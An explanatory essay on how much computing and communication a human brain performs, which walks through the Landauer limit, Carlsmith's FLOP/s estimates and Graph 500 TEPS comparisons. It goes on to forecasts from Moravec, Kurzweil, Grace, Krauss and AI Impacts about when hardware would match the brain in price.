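Physics sets a limit on how much a 20-watt brain can do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum is known as the Landauer limit. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it is

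1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

If the brain spent all its power on erasing bits, and did so with perfect efficiency, it could erase

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg gives a bound of 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, more than twice as high, using 1.3 × 10^-21 joules as the limit at body temperature. That is actually the limit at about −137 °C. Sharma puts the limit at 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule at 300 kelvin, or 7 × 10^21 per second at 20 watts, which agrees with the lower figure.

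Erasing one bit is much less computation than a FLOP. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits of input into about eight bits of output, so a machine that doesn't keep its inputs erases about eight bits per addition. At that rate, the bound allows a little under 10^21 additions per second. Higher precision would lower that number further.

The brain almost certainly operates far below this ceiling. Sandberg cites a simple model of a neural network that loses about one bit of information per spike. If 10^11 neurons each fired once a second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits a second, which would require 3 × 10^-10 watts at the Landauer limit. The brain uses nearly 10^11 times as much power.

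The bound applies to how much information the brain can erase, so it doesn't strictly limit the computation a digital computer would need to imitate the brain. A physical process that uses almost no energy in the brain may take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but thinks the required FLOP/s are unlikely to exceed the bounds it suggests.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

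Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain on any cognitive task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that doing so takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also gives a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for one type of brain model.

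These probabilities are the personal judgement of Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy. The experts were not a representative sample, and their selection probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. But Carlsmith also found the arguments for figures below the range stronger than those for figures above it. For instance, the brain seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent the same thing. In one study, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions, so a program might be able to replace a group of neurons with a few variables.

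The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s assumes suitable software and memory, and it is an amount that would probably be enough, not the minimum. It is also not the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, a term that Carlsmith thinks could mean several different things: the computing needed to do the same tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with a system that engineers could realistically find by training. These amounts could differ greatly.

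### The case for 10^21

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from dendrites. They have ion channels and can produce local spikes, whether or not the neuron as a whole fires. In simple models, they are just wires that carry inputs to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. A count of the spikes a neuron sends out does not include this activity.

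Some activity in dendrites looks like computation. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a simulated human neuron whose dendrites could produce about 25 independent local spikes at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. It also describes a human dendrite that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. This is the logical operation XOR, which a single unit in a simple artificial network can't perform.

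How much arithmetic this adds depends on how closely a model has to match the neuron. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Bartlett Mel and colleagues predicted the average firing rate of a detailed neuron model with a two-layer artificial network, one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* contrasts work on average firing rates with a later study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which had the much harder goal of predicting each spike, and the voltage in the cell body, millisecond by millisecond.

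Beniaguev and colleagues fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to reproduce its output. A good match required a network of seven layers with 128 units each, or about 1,000 artificial units for one neuron. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which help produce the local spikes in dendrites. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

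A thousand units may not sound like much, but each one combines many inputs over a stretch of time. Carlsmith works out the cost. The first layer takes 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 units, which is 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. That is roughly ten million for every millisecond of activity, or 20 million FLOPs, so

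20 million × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This figure is two million times Carlsmith's central estimate. With 10^4 synapses per neuron and one spike a second at each, that is two million FLOPs per synaptic event, compared with one in the simple model. The figure doesn't include learning, and the network imitates a simulated neuron, which may leave out things that matter.

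### Does imitating a neuron cost more than doing its job?

Beniaguev and colleagues regard the size of their network as an upper limit, because a more thorough search might find a smaller one that works as well. The brain may also not need the precision they aimed for. Neuroscientists still disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters and when only the average rate does. If the rate is enough for most purposes, a network like the one from 2003 would be sufficient, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

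Because dendrites branch like a tree, including their computation raises an estimate by a limited factor if the estimate already counts every input at every time step. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and passes the total through one non-linear step that takes ten. That makes 1,010 FLOPs. Now suppose it has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before passing the result on. This takes 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. A branching tree can't have more of these steps than it has inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most. This limit doesn't apply to an estimate that counts FLOPs only when a spike arrives. In that case, computing 100 or 1,000 dendritic steps every millisecond could multiply the total by roughly 100 or 1,000.

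A more basic objection is that predicting what something does can take far more computing than the thing itself could provide. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, which could not do a supercomputer's work. Carlsmith illustrates the possible error by applying the mechanistic method to a V100 chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10^14. An error of that size would account for most of the gap between 10^21 and 10^15, although there is no reason to expect the same factor for a brain.

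The Landauer bound supports this objection. Arithmetic at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s would erase about 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second if each 8-bit operation erased eight bits, which is more than twice what a perfectly efficient 20-watt brain could erase. So the brain can't be doing this much arithmetic in the ordinary, irreversible way, and at least some of the estimated operations must come from imitating biology digitally. A digital computer might still need those operations if there were no simpler way to do what a neuron does.

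Beniaguev and colleagues suggested that teaching a real cortical neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits, could help settle the matter. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are far more powerful than simple models allow, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's study, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. The evidence for 10^21 shows that copying a neuron in detail takes a lot of computing, but not that the brain uses all that detail. 10^15 remains the better guess for the computing needed to do what the brain does, though scientists can't rule out a much higher figure because they don't know what most of the brain's circuits do.

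### How researchers use the figure in 2026

Researchers still rely on these estimates. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asks how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence might exist by 2050. One approach divides the computing power available for such systems by the amount each one needs. For a human-sized mind, Shiller adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but warns that neurons are noisy and sensitive to timing and to their chemical surroundings, so their activity doesn't convert neatly into FLOPs. In one case Shiller considers, these systems have a total of 10^24 FLOP/s in 2045, which would be enough for a billion human-sized minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or a thousand at 10^21.

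In the May 2026 study of how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support, Sharma uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s and a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma attributes the spread to what researchers choose to count. Counting spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and adding the processing in dendrites and the slower chemical signals raises the figure. Sharma's central value is ten times Shiller's, so the same hardware is equivalent to a tenth as many brains. Sharma calculates that all the energy humanity now uses could power about two billion brain-equivalents if it went to AI computing. At 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, well above Sharma's range, the same energy would power 20,000.

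## What follows from counting signals across synapses?

Converting synaptic events to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how much arithmetic each event is equivalent to. To avoid this assumption, AI Impacts in 2015 treated each synaptic event as a message and compared the brain's message rate with that of supercomputers, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

### The Graph 500 benchmark

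TEPS comes from Graph 500, a ranking of supercomputers first published in 2010. Its organisers wanted a test for jobs that consist mostly of looking things up, such as analysing social networks, because existing benchmarks were poor predictors of how well a machine would do them. The older TOP500 ranking, for example, scores machines on arithmetic with decimal numbers.

The benchmark times searches through a large random graph. The computer generates a list of edges, which are links between pairs of points, and builds the graph from the list. It then picks 64 starting points at random and runs a breadth-first search from each. A breadth-first search visits every point one link away from the start, then every point two links away, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The program records which point led to each new one, and the benchmark checks that these records describe a valid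 search. The score in TEPS is the number of edges covered divided by the time taken.

Each entry has a "scale", which gives the size of its graph:

points = 2^scale

edges = 16 × points

A scale-41 graph, for instance, has 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion edges.

The search involves almost no arithmetic. Its speed depends on how fast the machine can fetch data, because the next point could be anywhere in memory, including in another cabinet across the network.

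### The case for measuring communication

AI Impacts suspected that moving data limits both brains and large computers more than arithmetic does. A computer with more processors needs disproportionately more connections to keep them all in quick contact. Ten processors form 45 pairs, for example, and 100 form 4,950. Much of the brain's mass and energy also goes to wiring, and would probably have evolved to serve other uses if extra communication were worth little. AI Impacts put communication at no less than 10% of the brain's energy. It presented much of this as an impression, and accepted that a machine with a different design might have a different bottleneck.

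A recent simulation gives the idea some support. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a program that modelled 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It ran at 24 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed at full precision. The same machine reaches about 80% of its peak on the TOP500's arithmetic test. Waiting for data is a likely reason for the difference. Another possible reason is that much of the machine's peak speed comes from circuits for multiplying matrices, which may be of little use for simulating spikes.

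Communication is also easier to count than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, while nobody knows how the brain represents its calculations. AI Impacts expected custom chips to make arithmetic much cheaper without helping communication as much, so a price based on communication would go out of date more slowly than one based on arithmetic.

AI Impacts' TEPS estimate for the brain multiplies synapses by firing rate, as Merkle, Kurzweil and Tegmark did to estimate operations, so it is not independent of estimates based on computation, although AI Impacts described TEPS as a relatively independent complement to them. The two methods differ on the machine's side. In AI Impacts' 2015 prices, one FLOP/s cost $7 × 10^-14 an hour and one TEPS cost $2.6 × 10^-10, about 3,700 times as much. At one FLOP per synaptic event, the brain-equivalent that AI Impacts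 priced at thousands of dollars an hour in TEPS would have cost between about $1 and $45 an hour, less than many professionals earn.

### From synapses to a date

AI Impacts used 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

low: 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS

high: 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

That is 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS (billions of TEPS). Most of this 36-fold range comes from the firing rate. Applying Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex to the whole brain would narrow the range to 29,000 to 51,000 GTEPS.

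The fastest machine on the Graph 500 list at the time was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It reached 23,751 GTEPS, which was already within the lower end of the brain's range.

AI Impacts priced communication at $11,000 per GTEPS. Sequoia itself fits this figure well, since it cost roughly $250 million, or about $10,500 per GTEPS. Spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, $11,000 comes to $0.25 an hour, and energy brings the total to $0.26. The hourly price of a brain-equivalent was therefore

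low: 18,000 × $0.26 ≈ $4,700

high: 640,000 × $0.26 ≈ $170,000

The last step was to work out when this would fall below $100 an hour, the cost of a fairly expensive human worker. With a tenfold fall in price every four years,

low: 4 × log(4,700 / 100) ≈ 7 years

high: 4 × log(170,000 / 100) ≈ 13 years

AI Impacts published the estimate in May 2015, so these waits end in 2022 and 2028. The weakest input was the tenfold fall every four years, which AI Impacts inferred from the price of FLOP/s and the relationship between FLOP/s and TEPS. AI Impacts said it was fairly unsure of this rate.

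### Is a spike like a traversed edge?

A brain can't run the benchmark, so the comparison depends on several assumptions, most of which AI Impacts listed. One is that following an edge in a graph does the same job as sending a spike across a synapse. A spike could carry more information if its exact timing matters. AI Impacts' researchers hadn't studied this closely, but one of them expected it to change the result by less than a factor of two, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to each message. A computer's messages also need an address, which takes 41 bits to identify one point among 2.2 trillion. A spike doesn't need one because its fibre already leads to the right place.

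Graph 500's scoring method is a bigger problem for the comparison. A breadth-first search needs only one route to each point, so once a fast program has found a link from a new point to the part of the graph it has already searched, it can skip the point's other links. The score counts those links anyway. A brain simulation can't skip synapses this way, because each arriving spike may change whether the receiving neuron fires. A machine's TEPS score therefore probably overstates how many synaptic events it could handle.

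A simulation can also save effort because a neuron sends the same spike to thousands of synapses. The program can send one copy to each processor that holds some of those synapses and distribute it from there, which is why the simulation on LineShine broadcasts spikes. With 10^11 neurons firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, the brain produces 10^10 to 2 × 10^11 spikes a second, roughly two or three thousand times fewer than its synaptic events. Most of the work would then happen in each processor's own memory, which is faster and uses less energy than the network. It is unclear how far this offsets the ignored links.

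AI Impacts also assumed that the shape of the graph makes little difference. The largest benchmark graphs in 2014 had about twenty times as many points as the brain has neurons, but each point had only about 32 links (edges), compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron. AI Impacts argued that the total number of edges matters most, because a group of ten connected points with ten edges each behaves much like a single point with about 90. It expected total work to grow in proportion to edges × log(edges). By that rule, a graph with 320 trillion edges takes only about 7% more work per edge than one with 35 trillion. Random graphs should also be harder to process than brains, because a brain has many short connections that a programmer could keep within one processor.

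Since then, Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with more than 150,000 nodes, has searched a graph with about 140 trillion edges, close to AI Impacts' lower figure for the brain's synapses. Graph 500 lists this scale-43 run at 204,000 GTEPS. So a computer can reach speeds within the brain's range on a graph almost as large as the brain's, at least for this kind of search.

Timing could still be a problem for a simulation that runs as fast as a living brain. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, gets high scores partly by grouping small messages into large batches before sending them. The simulation would have to deliver its spikes every millisecond or so, which leaves less time to fill a batch.

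The estimate also leaves out signals inside neurons, such as local spikes in dendrites, so it could be too low. It assumes that synapses carry spikes at the same average rate as neurons fire. The true count is higher if the busiest neurons have more synapses than the rest, and lower if they have fewer.

AI Impacts suggested reading the result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain's neurons, connections and firing, but it isn't a lower bound for AI in general. In describing its Graph 500 run, NVIDIA contrasts the irregular structure of a graph with the dense, orderly structure of an image or language model. A chip can read such a model's weights in long consecutive blocks, without looking up each one separately, so a price based on TEPS may be far too high for an AI that doesn't imitate the brain's wiring.

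### What happened to the price

In November 2025 NVIDIA announced a record of 410 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). A cluster of 8,192 H100 chips in Dallas, belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave, set the record by searching a scale-41 graph. It took first place on that month's Graph 500 list. Fugaku came second, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025). Graph 500 took entries for its next list until June 1, 2026, so a newer machine may have beaten the record.

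The record is 17 times Sequoia's speed and well inside the brain's range, about 23 times the low estimate and 64% of the high one. But the forecast was about price, and NVIDIA didn't publish the cost of the run. Suppose one H100 rents for $2.50 an hour:

8,192 × $2.50 = $20,480 an hour

$20,480 / 410,000 GTEPS ≈ $0.05 per GTEPS-hour

That is about a fifth of the 2015 price of $0.26. If the price had fallen tenfold every four years over the same ten and a half years, it would have dropped by a factor of 10^(10.5/4), or about 420, to $0.0006.

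The rent is an assumption, but no plausible rent would match the trend. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a GTEPS-hour costs $0.03, and at $5 it costs $0.10. To match the trend, an H100 would have to rent for about three cents an hour. The chip can draw 700 watts, so its electricity alone can cost seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

A rental price also includes the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit, while the 2015 price covered only hardware and energy. If a buyer paid $50,000 for each chip and its share of the servers and network, the hardware would cost about $1,000 per GTEPS, down from $11,000 in 2015. That elevenfold fall is larger than fivefold but far smaller than 420-fold.

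At $0.05 per GTEPS-hour, a brain-equivalent costs between $900 and $32,000 an hour. The low end was forecast to reach $100 an hour in 2022, but was still nine times that in late 2025. The high end is forecast to reach $100 by 2028, which would require a further 320-fold fall. With Lennie's firing rate, the forecast date for reaching $100 would have been 2022 or 2023, and the price in late 2025 would have been about $1,400 to $2,600 an hour.

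A fivefold fall in ten and a half years is equivalent to a tenfold fall about every 15 years. This is close to the slower pace that AI Impacts had noticed in the price of FLOP/s by 2017. If that pace continued, the low end would reach $100 around 2040 and the high end after 2060. These dates are very rough because they are based on only two prices, one of which depends on an assumed rent.

Much of even the fivefold fall came from software. Eos, NVIDIA's own cluster of 416 nodes with eight H100s each, reached 39,085 GTEPS on an earlier Graph 500 list, or about 12 GTEPS per chip. The record run got 50 from the same type of chip, after NVIDIA's engineers rewrote the search to let the chips message one another directly, without going through ordinary processors. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the Eos result would cost $0.21 per GTEPS-hour, barely less than in 2015. The two runs searched graphs of different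 sizes and used different networks, so software may not explain the whole difference.

This makes the future price harder to predict from hardware trends. Another programming improvement could cut it severalfold within a year, but such improvements don't arrive at a steady rate. Chip designers have put much of their effort into arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision, or about 20,000 FLOPs in the time it takes to traverse one edge. A single H100, which costs $2.50 an hour, matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing, but matching the brain in TEPS takes between 360 and 12,800 H100s.

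### The electricity for a brain-equivalent

Graph 500 also ranks machines by energy efficiency. In its *November 2025 Green* (2025) list, the best result for a small graph is from Tianhe-HNU, a single machine that reached 1,845 GTEPS on 83 watts, or 22 GTEPS per watt. The brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS on 20 watts comes to 900 to 32,000 GTEPS per watt, which makes it 40 to 1,400 times as efficient.

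Energy parity is therefore a long way off, but the electricity would still be cheap. At Tianhe-HNU's efficiency, a brain-equivalent uses 0.8 to 29 kilowatts, which costs 8 cents to $2.90 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware makes up most of the price. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the chip's electricity is at most about 3% of that.

Tianhe-HNU's listed power of 83 watts may be too low. The main Graph 500 list describes it as a 64-core machine with Intel Xeon E7-4850 v4 processors, which have 16 cores and a rating of 115 watts each. Four of these processors would normally use far more than 83 watts when busy. However, a custom machine in Haifa achieved almost the same efficiency on a graph four times as large.

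A more serious problem is that the graph is far smaller than the brain's network. Tianhe-HNU searched a scale-26 graph, with 67 million points and about 1.1 billion edges. The brain has roughly 170,000 to 300,000 times as many synapses as this graph has edges. The graph takes up a few gigabytes, so it fits in one computer and no message has to cross a network. Just listing which neuron each of the brain's synapses leads to would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Ten copies of Tianhe-HNU would match the low estimate of the brain's TEPS on about 830 watts, but they would be searching ten small, unconnected graphs.

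The efficiency results for larger graphs show how much this could matter:

| System | Edges | GTEPS per watt | Power for a brain-equivalent | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-HNU | 1.1 billion | 22 | 0.8–29 kW | $0.08–$2.90 |
| Tianhe Exa-node Prototype | 17 billion | 6.3 | 2.8–101 kW | $0.28–$10 |
| TSUBAME4.0 | 34 billion | 0.0136 | 1.3–47 MW | $130–$4,700 |
| Human brain | 180–320 trillion | 900–32,000 | 20 W | $0.002 |

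The Tianhe Exa-node Prototype, the most efficient machine in the large-graph category, is also a single computer. TSUBAME4.0, a cluster of 128 computers in Japan, is more than 400 times less efficient, even though its graph is only twice as large. At TSUBAME4.0's efficiency, the electricity for a brain-equivalent would cost more than $100 an hour, excluding hardware.

TSUBAME4.0 may be an unusually poor example, since its operators may not have tuned it for efficiency. NVIDIA didn't publish the power used in its record run, but if every chip drew its full 700 watts, the run achieved about 0.07 GTEPS per watt, five times as much as TSUBAME4.0. At that rate, a brain-equivalent would need about $25 to $900 of electricity an hour for the chips alone. The run's graph had 35 trillion edges, much closer to the brain's size than any graph in the table, so the run is the better guide to how much energy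 a networked machine would use. On this estimate, the brain is 13,000 to 450,000 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's machine, compared with 40 to 1,400 times for Tianhe-HNU.

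## How have forecasters turned the gap into a date?

The TEPS forecast was one of a series that began in the 1970s. Most of the others are based on operations rather than messages. The forecasters all estimate the gap between computers and the brain and how long hardware will take to close it, but their dates range from the mid-1980s to 2135.

### Moravec's moving target

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traces his interest in the problem to the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was much too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

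In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that computers of the time were about a million times too slow. He calculated the gap in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a whole million-point image. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times slower. Second, he assumed that each of 40 billion neurons could switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The computer's rate was 8.5 × 10^6 bits per second. Moravec described this gap as "about a million", although the factor is nearly five million.

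Moravec thought $1,000 would buy the parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them, enough to match one person, would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. Matching one person would then cost $1 million by the late 1980s. This forecast was far too low. By his own later figures, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS in 1990, roughly the speed of a PDP-10, so a million such machines would still have cost $1 billion.

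Moravec's 2004 account lists how his estimates changed:

| When | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first figure came from comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. The other two were scaled up from the retina. The 1980s figure used the number of neurons, and the 1990s figure used volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Between the last two forecasts, the computing required per dollar rose a hundredfold, since the estimate of the brain's operations was ten times higher and the machine had to cost a tenth as much. The date barely moved because the price of computing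 had started to fall faster.

The last forecast in the table, from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), was that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* puts the gap at a factor of a million for a personal computer in 1999. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, so the gap would close in 2019 at one doubling a year, or in 2029 at one every 18 months.

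Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly use his brainpower for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree. The check is weak because he had no independent measurement of that efficiency.

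The hardware arrived roughly on time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 to $40,000 and its useful speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s by one conversion, which hardware reached in 2023. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the target is 10^14 FLOP/s, three or four times what $1,000 bought.

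Moravec's target for memory is further off. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and noted that computers had always had about one megabyte per MIPS. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much data in fast memory would take 1,250 of them, at a cost of about $40 million to $50 million. Other storage is far cheaper but too slow for a program that has to read all its data every second.

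In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robot brains running at 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His date for the hardware was earlier.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used a similar method but assumed a higher computing capacity for the brain and faster progress. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by counting synaptic events. He expected $1,000 to buy this capacity around 2023, and one cent around 2037. Elsewhere in the essay, he says supercomputers will match the brain in 2010 and personal computers "around 2020".

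Moravec's graph also curved upwards, but Kurzweil put the acceleration into a formula. Looking at 49 machines from the twentieth century, he found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. His explanation was that better computers help engineers to design the next ones, while spending on computing also grows. The curve he fitted was

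calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000 this gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 × 10^9. The curve passes 2 × 10^16 late in 2023, which agrees with his date. In 2000 the curve was growing tenfold every four years. If growth had stayed at that rate, the date would have been about 2028, so the acceleration in the essay's title brings it forward by only about four years.

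Kurzweil's target was 600 to 800 times the speed that $1,000 worth of H100 provided in 2023. At the chip's best-case speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the gap would be 150 to 200 times. Speed per dollar had risen about 12,000-fold in the 23 years since his starting point of 2000, or a doubling every 20 months. This was slower than in the 1990s, although he had expected progress to speed up.

Kurzweil wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years. That is true only if prices fall as fast as he expected. His estimate for the brain was also probably too high. Assuming one spike a second instead of 200 lowers it to 10^14, and $1,000 of hardware in 2023 reached a quarter to a third of that. The high brain estimate would have offset much of the error from expecting prices to fall too fast.

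He called the hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, so he did not treat the hardware date as the date AI would reach that level. He expected engineers to get the software largely by scanning brains and copying their design.

### A brain for $3 an hour

By 2015, hardware prices could be compared directly with wages. Grace (2015) estimated that renting one FLOP/s for an hour cost about $10^-13. She converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found between the two measures in real computers. The price of a brain was then

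3 × 10^13 × $10^-13 = $3 an hour

That was about a thirtieth of the cost of a $100-an-hour worker. At a tenfold fall in price every four years, a factor of 30 takes about six years, so the crossing would have happened around 2009. Grace applied the same prices to other estimates of the brain:

| Source of the estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Falls to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
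| Kurzweil, in a later book | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail within neurons | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Every row uses the same hardware price, wage and trend, so the 46 years between the first and last dates come entirely from differences in the operation count.

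Grace's reading of Moravec's figures gives a date more than a decade earlier than his because she thought people would pay more for the machine. Moravec thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on an artificial person when there were already millions of people, and that such machines would make sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace calculated that a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and lasts three years is worth about $1 million. A $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for three years would cost $0.16 an hour, hundreds of times less than it could earn. Her threshold is better for deciding when a working system would be worth running. Moravec's makes more sense for research, because laboratories can rarely use a machine worth millions for years on something that may not work.

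Grace pointed out that if the $3 figure was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so either matching a brain takes far more than 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s or cheap hardware isn't enough to start it.

Her price trend held up fairly well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that 10^15 FLOP/s on an H100 cost $2.50 an hour in 2023. At that rate, the price of one FLOP/s had fallen 40-fold since 2015, compared with the hundredfold fall she projected. Some of that fall came from switching to less precise arithmetic. Enough computing power to match the 10^16 estimate then cost $25 an hour, below the $100 mark, while matching the 10^18 estimate still cost $2,500.

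### Krauss's 120 years

The physicist Lawrence Krauss reached a much later date by comparing power instead of price. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. He gave the brain 10 watts, half the usual figure. The calculation is short:

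10^13 watts / 10 watts = 10^12, or about 40 doublings

40 doublings × 3 years = 120 years

Krauss estimated that computers had recently taken three years to double their operations per joule. At that rate, they would reach energy parity with the brain in 2135, after 40 doublings. He thought so many doublings were extremely unlikely without a basic change in how computers work.

Sandberg challenged both inputs. According to Koomey's law, an observed trend in the efficiency of computers, the energy per operation halves every 1.57 years. That change alone gives

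40 × 1.57 ≈ 63 years

and moves the date to 2078.

Krauss didn't say how many operations he thought a brain performs, so Sandberg inferred a number from the 10-terawatt figure. The world's computers, many of them old and inefficient, used about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation on average. At that rate, 10 terawatts allows 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain. Graphics chips used about one nanojoule or less, which would raise the implied figure to 10^22. Sandberg also noted that a graphics chip running on about 100 watts could already transcribe speech reasonably well. If a whole mind took 10 terawatts, that chip would equal a hundred-billionth of a brain, which is hard to reconcile with what it could do.

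The forecast date depends as much on the starting efficiency as on the doubling time. Sandberg cites the Titan X, an NVIDIA graphics card that used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. At that efficiency, Krauss's implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second would need 16 gigawatts. That leaves about 31 doublings in efficiency, which would take 92 years at Krauss's rate and 48 at Sandberg's. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would need 40 kilowatts, which is 2,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Closing that gap takes 11 doublings, or 33 years at Krauss's rate and 17 at Sandberg's.

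Krauss's inputs give 120 years until AI matches the brain's energy use, but AI could become affordable long before that. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 terawatts costs $1 billion an hour. Cutting that to $100 an hour requires energy efficiency to improve by a factor of 10^7, or about 23 doublings. That would take 70 years at Krauss's rate and 37 at Sandberg's. These estimates exclude the price of the machine.

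### AI Impacts' range of 55 years

In 2017 AI Impacts replaced single figures with ranges. Its brain estimate, 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, used TEPS as a stand-in for computation. Dividing by the $2.6 million that a buyer could afford to spend on a machine replacing a $100-an-hour human for three years gave the performance needed per dollar:

H = 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

Cheap hardware in 2017 offered

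C = 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar

and performance per dollar was growing by between 16% and 78% a year, so R was between 1.16 and 1.78. The formula T = log_R(H/C) then gave

earliest: log_1.16(0.4 × 10^10 / 30 × 10^9) ≈ −14 years

latest: log_1.16(13 × 10^10 / 0.3 × 10^9) ≈ 41 years

so the crossing could have come at any time from 2003 to 2058.

Both ends of the range use the slowest growth rate, because slower growth moves each end further from zero. If hardware is already 7.5 times better than it needs to be, slower progress means it passed the target longer ago. With the faster rate of 1.78, the same inputs give −3.5 to 10.5 years.

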